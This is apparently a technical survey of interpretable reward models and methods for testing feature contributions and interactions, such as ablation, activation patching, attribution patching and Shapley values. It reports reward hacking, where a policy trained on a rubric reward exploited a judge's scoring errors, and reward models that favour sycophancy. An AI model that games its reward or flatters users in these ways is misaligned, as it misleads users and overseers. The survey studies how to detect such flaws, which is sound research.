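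A concept-bottleneck model learns to predict the concepts itself and then uses only those predictions. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten concepts and, like ArmoRM, weight them according to the prompt. They criticise ArmoRM for repeating concepts, starting from a model already trained on the same preferences, and not testing the concept scores individually. They also introduce a method that chooses which concept labels to collect by estimating how much each would reduce the model's uncertainty. This improved concept accuracy faster than random choice and left preference accuracy about the same.

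However, Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the concept labels, so the experiment cannot show whether a sum fits real preferences. They also warn of leakage, where a concept score carries information beyond its concept. For example, a "readability" score might be slightly higher for correct answers, so the reward could depend on correctness through the readability score.

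### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often made for one particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways to turn it into a reward. A language model can judge each criterion separately, after which a formula adds up the results, or it can take in the whole rubric and give one overall score. Only the separate judgements produce a known combination. *RAR^2* (2026) writes the formula as

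S = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0),

where cᵢ is the score on criterion i. Dividing by the total positive weight makes scores comparable between prompts with rubrics of different lengths. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), linear sums are the default, although nonlinear formulas are also common. Designers may set the weights by hand, learn them from preferences or adapt them during training.

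Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied this to a whole specification of behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, and kept the 89 that varied enough in their experiments. Three language models each scored responses on these criteria and ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a linear model to find the weights on the criteria that best predicted the rankings.

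The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, this could easily have gone unnoticed. Gaebler and colleagues made the weight negative and fine-tuned the models on responses selected with the new reward. The models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for types of text left out of training. Changing the weights on political arguments also shifted the models' politics in the intended direction. The controls were not fully independent, since a higher weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal and more harmful.

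All of this used responses selected from a fixed pool, which gives a policy little chance to exploit the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead tested a policy trained directly on a rubric reward. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, the trained model gained 5.5 points on coverage but lost 28.1 on criteria written by physicians. Under a judge from the same family as the one used in training, it gained 17.7 and lost only 8.2. The share of physicians' criteria that this second judge marked as met and DeepSeek marked as unmet rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterward. Training had apparently exploited errors in the individual scores, even though the weighted sum of those scores was exact throughout.

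### What each design makes clear

| Design | Named parts | Exact | Still opaque | Accuracy against an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | SAE features, labelled after training | The sum | The layers that activate the features | 73.6 against 71.8 on RewardBench 2 |
| SparseRM | 256 SAE directions | The list of inputs | The small network and the language model | 94.4% against 94.7% with the whole vector, on safety |
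| ArmoRM | 19 rated qualities | The sum for a given prompt | The gate and the 19 scores | 89.0 against 83.6 on RewardBench |
| Compositional model | 13 questions and length | The sum | The language model's answers | 74% against 59% of comparisons won |
| Concept bottleneck | Ten concepts | The sum for a given prompt | The concept scores and the weights | No comparison with an ordinary model |
| Rubric with separate scores | Written criteria | The sum | The judge's scores | Agreement with ordinary models varies by task |

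The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. None shows a large loss in accuracy from making the last step readable, though several of the comparisons also changed the data or the size of the model. Gaebler and colleagues measured how often their rubric reward agreed with established reward models. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with safety, two of their three versions agreed with those models about as often as the models agreed with each other, but agreement was lower on the other tasks.

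### Is additivity a fair price for clarity?

When a reward is a sum of separate parts, developers can find a bad incentive and change it, as with Gemma's sycophancy, without working out how the change depends on every other feature. The sum also restricts what the reward can learn. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference labels, and ordinary reward models passed much of it on to the policies they trained. The rubric reward passed on little, because one of its criteria covered treating people differently but none covered which gender benefited.

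Designers can also include an interaction as one of the parts. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so no single weight on harshness would work. Gaebler and colleagues instead made "excessively harsh" and "excessively soft" separate criteria. Similarly, "correct and polite" can be a criterion. But designers have to think of each combination, and 89 criteria already form 3,916 pairs.

Good evidence suggests that people often don't judge by adding up scores for separate criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites an interview study in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules to decide who should get a kidney. The paper also proves that for some preferences, even an additive model with a freely chosen curve for each criterion does no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it meets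 all ten of its criteria, and each criterion is met independently half the time. The best weighted sum then explains only about 1% of the variation in acceptability.

Real ratings seem to be less extreme. On hotel reviews, Kitch and Shah's more flexible method had up to 69% less reducible error (the part a better model could remove) than a linear model, but the improvement was small relative to the noise in the ratings. A sum may be good enough if the goal is only to predict ratings, but training a policy on one is riskier.

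Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested this with rubrics in which some criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong. Their method, GEAR, multiplies a criterion's score by

q + (1 − q)λ

for each criterion it depends on, where q is the estimated probability that the other criterion is met and λ is the share of credit that survives if it is not. If correctness and politeness both have a weight of 1 and politeness depends on correctness with λ = 0, the reward before rescaling is C + CP, which is reward B. With λ = 0.2 and a judge who is 60% sure that the answer is correct, politeness keeps 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 68% of its credit.

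Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of reward. It averaged 66.4 on three benchmarks with the plain sum and 72.6 with GEAR. A strict rule that removed all credit whenever a prerequisite failed reached only 64.0, probably because it turned small judging errors into large changes in reward. The ordering was the same with a second language model.

GEAR's formula is nearly as easy to inspect as a sum, so a reward can be readable without being additive. But its dependencies must be specified in advance, and wherever one is missing, the reward is additive again.

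## Testing contributions by intervening on the model

In an ordinary reward model, a feature's contribution is calculated from a single run, so it describes only the last step of the computation. To find out what the score would be without the feature, researchers have to change the model's internal activity, run the remaining layers again and measure how the score changes. The change depends on what they replace the original activity with and on which tokens they replace it.

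### Ablation and the choice of replacement

To ablate an SAE feature, a researcher subtracts its part, zᵢdᵢ, from the vector h and runs the later layers on the result. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in h. Replacing h with a reconstruction that lacks the feature would also remove that error, so the measured effect would reflect both changes.

Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, because most features are inactive on most texts. It is often an unnatural value for a neuron, an attention head or an MLP. Suppose a neuron outputs 11 on a polite answer and 9 on a curt version of it, and the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of output. A researcher who wants to remove politeness from the polite answer has several options:

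| Replacement | Neuron's output | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two answers | 10 | −0.5 |
| Value from the curt answer | 9 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5.5 |

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such replacements on one scale. A dose of +1 keeps the original value, −1 inserts the value from the contrasting text, and 0 is the midpoint. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −10, ten times as far past the midpoint as a curt answer would go, so we can learn little about politeness from the resulting drop of 5.5 points.

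### Patching one response into another

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity with activity from a run on another text. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with three runs of a language model. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the activity at one layer and token copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activity was enough to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

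A preference pair supplies the two texts. Researchers can insert the rejected response's activity into the chosen response, which is called noising, or do the reverse, which is called denoising. The two directions can give different answers. Under reward B from the first section, C + CP, a correct, polite answer scores 2 and a wrong, curt one scores 0. Patching one property at a time gives:

| Property patched | Noising | Denoising |
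|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 falls to 0 | 0 rises to 1 |
| Politeness | 2 falls to 1 | 0 stays at 0 |

Politeness appears to be worth one point if we only use noising, and nothing if we only use denoising. Under reward A, noising and denoising both give 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 for politeness, so a disagreement between them is an early sign of an interaction.

Researchers often divide the patch's effect by the original gap, so that 1 means the patch removed the whole preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the result can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can widen the gap or overshoot.

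The choice of text pair also determines what the patch tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of pair to study multiple-choice questions. One kind moves the correct answer to a different letter, and the other changes the answer's content. A component that matters for the letter may not matter for the content. The texts in an ordinary preference pair differ in many such ways at once.

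The two responses usually differ in length. Token 40 might be a full stop in one response and the middle of a calculation in the other, so copying activity from position to position mixes activity from unrelated parts of the text. The cleanest pairs have the same number of tokens and differ in a word or two. Ablating a feature at every token needs no alignment, which is one reason to prefer it for long responses.

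### Estimating effects with gradients

Each patch or ablation needs its own run of the model. Nadaf's library takes about 30 minutes on one GPU to patch the 64 attention and MLP parts of an 8-billion-parameter reward model for a single pair. At the same speed, patching 32,000 SAE features would take about ten days.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a is the original activity and δ is the change that a patch would make, the true effect and the estimate are

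Δ = r(a + δ) − r(a) and Δ̂ = g · δ,

where g is the slope of the reward with respect to a. One forward pass and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find slopes) give g for every feature at every token.

Like the slope-based contributions described earlier, the estimate is exact only if the reward changes in a straight line. Suppose a feature for apologies lowers the reward by its activation, up to a limit of 1 point, and its activation is 3. The penalty has reached its limit, so the slope is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect, even though removing the feature would raise the reward by 1. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the original activation and the new one. With four points, at activations of 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75, the average slope is −0.25 and the estimate for removing the feature is 0.75.

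Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for curvature:

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H holds the second derivatives of the score. If the score is z² and a patch moves z from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The slope gives 4 and the correction supplies the other 4. Computing it costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. For larger changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

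They tested this on language models. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error and divided it by the range of true effects. In the name task below, the model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to".

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
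| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well in some cases and hardly at all in others, and a single step can make the error much worse. It would also fail in the apology example, because the slope there is constant around an activation of 3. Most of the error came from how later layers responded. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based only on the component would not work.

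A large correction relative to the first estimate also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, and its ratio of 1.32 was high enough to flag the estimate. In one GPT-2 test, correcting only the flagged components kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

Researchers can also use a few real patches to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a spread of components, take the median error and shift all the other estimates by that amount. With 256 real patches per layer, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with spending the same time patching only the components with the largest estimates. Shifting the other estimates by the median error of those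 largest components made them worse in eight of nine settings. The method has not yet been tested on sparse features.

### Ablating features in a GPT-J preference model

An early study of an open preference model (another name for a reward model) based on the language model GPT-J used a fast, approximate screen to choose which features to ablate. The researchers trained six SAEs with about 32,000 features each, on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. From a public set of about 160,000 preference pairs, they kept the 2,000 with the largest difference in score. They used attribution patching with four-step integrated gradients to narrow the features down to 300, then ablated those one at a time. Ablating every feature would have taken about 100 times as much compute.

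One feature in layer 12 was most active on "know" after "I don't". Removing it raised the score of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score did not change, because the feature was inactive there. The feature had therefore reduced the gap between the two scores by 1.23 points.

The researchers then wrote their own texts to test whether the features explained the model's odder preferences. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Ablating four related features lowered the score, but fully removed the increase in only two of the versions they tried. The model also gave low scores to web addresses and repeated text, and high scores to responses that told the user "You're right". In each case, ablating several related features reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. For repeated text, the ablations changed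 scores a lot on exact repeats, slightly on paraphrases and not at all on ordinary answers, so the features were at least fairly specific.

The rest of the gap could come from the SAE's reconstruction error, from other features that represent the same thing, or from information that bypassed the chosen layer. The texts also differed in punctuation and length, which affect the score. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

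One reader asked whether the SAEs had been worth using, since developers already read high-scoring responses, notice that many of them say "thank you", and add the phrase to other answers to see if the score rises. The researcher replied that features help people form hypotheses and notice unintended changes in an edited text. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length might also remove the final full stop, which a punctuation feature would show. But the study never compared the two approaches, and the researcher doubted that the method as it stood would find spurious features across a whole dataset without a hypothesis to start from.

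Another reader counted phrases in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. It is therefore unsurprising that the model gives lower scores to web addresses, and a simple count could have found this pattern. However, the reader knew which phrases to count because the SAE study had already identified them.

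### Contributions and patching effects in two reward models

The low correlations that Nadaf found between contributions and patching effects come from two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. The table shows how far through the network the score gap between responses reached half its final size, and the rank correlation between the absolute sizes of contributions and patching effects:

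| Category | Half the gap, Skywork | Half the gap, ArmoRM | Correlation, Skywork | Correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90% | 73% | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Safety | 90% | 78% | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Correctness | 91% | 64% | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Verbosity | 93% | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Average correlation | | | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The depths are averages over 200 pairs per category, or 95 for verbosity. They show when the gap appears in the reward head's output. The network may well have computed which response is better many layers earlier and stored the result in a direction that the head does not use. ArmoRM's depths also varied a lot between pairs. Its average gaps were only 0.02 to 0.10 points, and when the final gap is close to zero, small fluctuations can push the gap past the halfway mark early.

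In both models, the largest contributions came from the end of the network. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category compared. The patching results were very different. In one Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs in layers 31, 30 and 29 had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but their patching effects were near zero. The largest patching effects were 30.31 for the MLP in layer 0, 11.53 for the MLP in layer 1 and 6.09 for the attention part of layer 0.

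Nadaf concludes that contributions do not predict causal importance and attributes this to redundancy. In this explanation, parallel paths compensate if a late MLP fails, but nothing can make up for the loss of an early layer. The library's documentation recommends using contributions for exploration and confirming important claims by patching.

### Why the comparison is weaker than it looks

The advice is sensible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each comes from a single pair, the first in its category, so the comparison uses only three pairs per model. The 64 points behind each correlation are components of one network processing one pair, so they don't show how much the result varies between pairs. The sample was probably kept small because patching takes 30 minutes per pair, and patching all 695 pairs would take about two weeks per model on one GPU.

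The two measures also cover different tokens, since Nadaf reads contributions at the final token, while the patches replace a component's output throughout the response. A patch to layer 0 changes the input to every later layer at almost every token, so a large effect is unsurprising. The effect of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 for helpfulness pairs, which looks more like damage from mismatched tokens than a shift towards the rejected response.

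Redundancy cannot explain the result for the final MLP, because only normalization and the reward head follow layer 31, and no later layer can compensate. If the final MLP adds 5.60 points more to the preferred response than to the rejected one, swapping its output at the final token has to lower the score by about that much. Normalization could change the size of the drop but should not eliminate it.

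A more likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. According to Nadaf's description, it cuts the inserted activity to the length of the receiving response and copies it over the positions that both responses have. If the rejected response is shorter, the patch never reaches the preferred response's final token. Patching the final MLP or the attention part of layer 31 must then have exactly zero effect, because no later attention layer can move information from the patched tokens to the last one. The layers just before have only a few routes left to the final token. If the rejected response is longer, the patch does reach the final token, but the activity inserted there comes from the middle of the rejected response.

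When the rejected response is shorter, this procedure shrinks the measured effects of late layers, which have the largest contributions. This shrinkage could produce a negative correlation even if every contribution were accurate. Checking the response lengths in the three pairs would show whether this happened.

For ArmoRM, the library ignores the prompt-dependent weights and measures along the unweighted average of the model's 19 score directions, so neither contributions nor patching effects describe the actual reward.

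Nadaf also tested six concepts, such as agreement and hedging, by adding different amounts of each concept's direction to Skywork's final vector. The reward rose almost linearly with the amount added. This is expected for small changes, because only normalization and a linear head come after that vector. For all six concepts, the slope divided by the concept's alignment with the head was between 2.8 and 3.0, so the intervention added little to what the alignments had already shown.

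### When other components compensate

Compensation does happen earlier in a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text, though the compensation is incomplete and noisy.

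For example, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed three attention heads that help GPT-2 Small produce the correct name in the name task. The model's lead for that name changed by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. A researcher who relied on this ablation alone would conclude that the three heads hardly matter.

To find the backups, Gong and colleagues ablated every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads. Researchers could do the same in a reward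 model by, for example, ablating all the named features for apologies and then looking for features whose effects have grown.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most such components do not switch on. Suppose an early component adds 3 points to the reward, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever that component adds, leaving a net gain of 2 points. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the reward falls by 2, not 3. The later neuron follows the same rule as before, even though it seems to have made up for one of the lost points.

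A backup that becomes active and adds 1 point would also produce a drop of 2. Removing only part of the early component's output can distinguish the two explanations. If the researcher removes half, a neuron that subtracts a fixed share changes half as much as it would under full removal, while a backup that responds only to a large loss stays inactive.

In four language models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later directions responded linearly. Of these, 52 worked against the main signal and 16 worked with it. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses left out of the fit. The researchers had picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, which casts some doubt on the idea that the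 backup heads there are dormant.

None of these experiments used a reward model. If reward models behave similarly, a contribution of 3 and an effect of 2 can both be correct for the same component, because the contribution measures what the component adds, while the effect also includes the response of later layers.

### Patched states that never normally occur

A patch can also put the network into a state that no real text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that SAE reconstructions and other interventions moved states in real networks away from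 their natural distribution.

Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. In one example, a small network outputs "A" if any of three neurons is active, but the third neuron is never active on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B to a B input activates only this third neuron. The output changes to "A", as the researcher hoped, but through a mechanism the network never uses for real A inputs.

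The same could happen with reward B. Suppose the network also contains a neuron that computes ReLU(C + P − 2). Its output is always 0 for real answers, where C and P are at most 1. If a researcher triples the politeness of a correct answer to get a clearer result, the neuron's output rises to 2, and any change this causes in the score will look like an effect of politeness.

Nadaf's library checks for unnatural states by flagging any state with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance measures how far a point lies from the average, allowing for the spread and correlation of its coordinates. But for a normally distributed vector of 4,096 numbers, a typical natural state has a distance of about √4096 = 64, so the check as described would flag almost everything. The library then treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original gap, which would also catch components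 that really are important. A better threshold would come from the distances of real responses that were not used to fit the distribution.

An unusual combination of features can still be valid. Polite wrong answers, for example, may be rare in the data, but a researcher can write one and compare the patched state with the state that answer produces. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing each intervention in several contexts, because a patch that has no effect on one prompt can change the result on another.

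### A fair comparison

To test whether contributions predict effects, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of responses with equal numbers of tokens, each differing in one property. Analyse ordinary preference pairs separately.
2. For each component, subtract its contribution to one response from its contribution to the other, at the final token and with normalization included.
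3. Patch the component's output at the final token and send the change straight to the reward head, keeping the outputs of all other components fixed. This is the component's direct effect, and apart from changes in normalization it has to match the difference in contributions.
4. Repeat the patch while letting later layers respond, first at the final token and then at every token. The changes from one result to the next show how much influence passes through later layers and through other tokens.
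5. Patch in both directions, and include some partial doses.
6. Patch unrelated components with similar amounts of activity as a control.
7. Report effects with their signs, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling pairs, not components.

Three quick checks should come first. Patching nothing must reproduce the original score exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports this check for its own experiments. Copying the entire vector at every token of one layer must produce the other response's score. The final MLP must pass the test in step 3, which would probably have exposed the problem with unequal lengths.

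Patching only a sample of components keeps the running time manageable. For each kind of patch, testing ten components with large contributions and ten random ones would take about 9 minutes per pair at the speed of Nadaf's library, or 31 hours for 200 pairs. For SAE features, the researcher can use attribution patching to choose candidates, as in the GPT-J study, but the sample should include some features with low estimates to check for ones that the screening missed.

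If the contributions match the direct effects but not the effects measured when later layers can respond, the contributions are accurate only for the direct effects. The researcher would then have to look in the later layers for the rest of the explanation.

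## Measuring interactions between features

Contributions and single ablations describe one feature at a time. To find out whether a reward model adds the effects of two features or makes the effect of one depend on the other, researchers have to remove each feature separately and then both together.

### The two-by-two test

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define an interaction by what a sum cannot do. Features i and j do not interact if the score equals one function that ignores i plus another that ignores j. When each feature is either present (1) or removed (0), four scores are enough to check this:

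interaction = r(1, 1) − r(1, 0) − r(0, 1) + r(0, 0).

Reward A from the first section, which adds points for correctness and politeness, gives 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. Reward B, which gives points for politeness only in correct answers, gives 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The interaction also equals the sum of the two single-ablation effects minus the effect of the joint ablation. Under B, removing correctness from a correct, polite answer lowers the reward by 2 points, removing politeness lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

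A result of zero holds only for the values tested. If a neuron computes ReLU(X₁ + X₂) and each input is 0 or 1, the test gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If each input is −1 or 1, it gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

The test should use the reward itself, because converting rewards into probabilities can create a false interaction. For example, if a researcher converts A's scores into the probability of beating a wrong, curt answer, the test gives 0.88 − 0.82 − 0.62 + 0.50 = −0.06, although A is a plain sum. Adding a constant to all four scores, such as a bonus for medical prompts, doesn't change the result because it cancels out.

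Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of responses, so some interactions reflect only the scale of the scores. For example, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4 have an interaction of 1, but rescaling them to 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes it without changing the order. No order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction in B, because politeness changes the scores of correct answers only.

### Equal credit for different rewards

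Many explanations give each feature a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as an average over orderings. Start with every feature removed, add the features back one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score. The average change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value. For a correct, polite answer and a wrong, curt baseline, the calculation is:

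| Order | Correctness in A | Politeness in A | Correctness in B | Politeness in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Politeness first | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two rewards get identical explanations because the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the features involved, as Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *INSTASHAP*. B's one point of interaction becomes half a point for each feature. Enouen and Liu suggest trusting Shapley values only where an additive model can match the original's accuracy. That check is useful, but B could pass it, since an additive model explains 91% of its variation.

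*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives another example, X₁ + 2X₂X₃. When all three features are 1 and the baseline is 0, each gets a Shapley value of 1, even though removing X₂ lowers the output twice as much as removing X₁. Sivill and Flach instead give X₂ and X₃ a joint credit of 2.

Reward model research often measures only how much credit each feature deserves individually. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, adds structured features to a reward model and analyses them using Shapley values and correlations with the score. Neither measure would reliably distinguish A from B.

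### Redundant and gated features

Interactions can also be negative. Suppose two features, X₁ and X₂, both detect an apology, and the reward is max(X₁, X₂). When both are active, removing either one leaves the reward at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A researcher who ablates features one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

A negative interaction does not always mean redundancy. For example, a wrong, polite answer scores 0 under reward B. Making it curt leaves the score at 0, making it correct raises it to 2, and changing both gives 1. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, the same as for the two apology features, but correctness and politeness are not substitutes, because politeness raises the score only when the answer is correct.

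Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls this second case gating. In both gating and redundancy, the feature has an effect when added to the baseline and none when removed from the full answer. Oh distinguishes the two by testing whether the other features, without this one, reproduce at least half of the lost effect. The second apology feature does, since it raises the reward from 0 to 1 by itself. In the politeness example, the other feature is the wrongness of the answer, which lowers the baseline's score from 1 to 0, so it does not substitute for politeness.

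Oh tested this on functions with known structure. Interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases, while Oh's labels identified them 74 to 76% of the time. The models used tabular data such as insurance records, but the rule needs only the four scores, so researchers can apply it to a reward model. At a minimum, they should publish all four scores, not just the interaction.

### When other features change the interaction

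With more than two features, the result can depend on which of the others are present. Tsang and colleagues test each pair twice, once with all the other features present and once with all of them removed, and average the squared results. The Shapley-Taylor index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose averages over orderings instead. For each order, it applies the two-by-two test with only those features present that come before both members of the pair. Each single feature gets its effect when added alone to the baseline. For two features, this gives:

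| Reward | First feature | Second feature | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| max(X₁, X₂) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The values of the Shapley-Taylor index always add up to the difference between the full score and the baseline, while those of the older Shapley interaction index may not. If a reward gives 1 point only to answers that are correct, polite and short, the Shapley-Taylor index assigns 1/3 to each of the three pairs. The older index assigns 1/2 to each, so the pairs alone add up to 1.5 points.

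Averages can also hide an interaction completely. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use a function in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that is 1 when an odd number of three features is present and 0 otherwise. The first two features have an interaction of −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present, so the average is zero. Depending on the interaction index, every pair scores either zero or ±0.25, and neither score describes the function. Aghilar and colleagues instead record the largest positive and negative interactions over all combinations of the other features. They applied this method to ten attention heads in GPT-2, with 1,024 combinations, and separated heads that back each other up from heads that work together.

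Testing every combination is impossible when there are many features, because 300 features have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) estimates the indices from a random sample of combinations and uses each run of the model to update the estimate for every pair. The estimates are correct on average, but halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many runs. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) need fewer runs because they assume that only a few interactions matter. In tests on sentiment classification and image captioning, about 200 terms were often enough to reproduce a model's behaviour. The results of all these methods depend on how the researcher chooses to remove features, and sampling more combinations cannot correct a bad choice.

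### Functional ANOVA and correlated features

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) measures interactions over a whole set of responses. It splits the score into a constant, one function for each feature, one for each pair of features, and so on. If the features are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the variance of the score.

For reward B with four equally common kinds of answer, the total variance is 0.6875. Correctness accounts for 0.5625 of it, and politeness and the interaction between the two account for 0.0625 each. The best sum misses the interaction, which is 9% of the variance. If nine answers in ten are correct, the interaction's share falls to 5%, because there are fewer wrong answers to compare with the correct ones.

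Enouen and Liu note that the variances no longer add up this way when features are correlated. The value that replaces a removed feature also starts to matter. Researchers can use a fixed baseline such as zero, draw a value at random from the whole dataset (marginal replacement), or draw one that fits the remaining features (conditional replacement).

Suppose half the answers are correct and polite and the other half are wrong and curt. The average score under reward A is 1. With conditional replacement, each feature implies the other, so the expected score is 2 whether we keep correctness, politeness or both. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, even though A is a plain sum. With marginal replacement, the interaction is 2 − 1.75 − 1.25 + 1 = 0.

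Sivill and Flach describe this as the difference between an interaction in the data and one in the model. A fixed baseline or marginal replacement is better for learning how a reward model combines its features. But both can put the network into unnatural states, so researchers should also score some real answers with the missing combination, in this case polite wrong answers.

### Interactions behind a linear head

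A linear reward head passes on any interactions that earlier layers produce. The first section described a network with a neuron for "correct and polite". That neuron's output has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which the head adds to the reward.

The interactions a researcher can find depend on the layer the features come from. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that features cannot interact if everything after them is linear. In a reward model, this applies to features taken after the final normalization. By then, a single feature such as "correct and polite" may already encode the interaction. Likewise, the SAE features in Zhang and colleagues' reward model, SARM, cannot interact in its reward, but the properties of the text that activate them can.

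Researchers can find the interaction only by ablating features in an earlier layer or changing the text. They can still use the final layer to check their code, since any interaction they find there after normalization must be an error.

Features can interact wherever they enter the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies this with crosscoders, a kind of SAE that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. For each neuron, it finds the feature with the largest input, measures how much the other features add, and multiplies this by the strength of the neuron's output. This takes little compute, but gives only an upper limit on the interaction. The actual interaction may be smaller, because the effects of two features that share a neuron still add up exactly if the neuron stays on the linear part of its activation function.

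In a small language model trained on children's stories, the largest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input on average. In one layer, keeping only that feature for each neuron and token preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on shared inputs raised the preserved share to 63%. Many features therefore share neurons by default, although different training can reduce the overlap.

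### Measurements on sparse features

No one seems to have published measurements of pairwise interactions between SAE features inside an ordinary reward model. The GPT-J study ablated related features together, but mainly to measure how much of a preference they explained. The best evidence about these interactions comes from language models.

Ma and colleagues removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token of each prompt, and measured behaviours such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They fitted an additive formula with 17 coefficients and a pairwise formula with 137 to the results from 256 subsets, then tested both on another 128.

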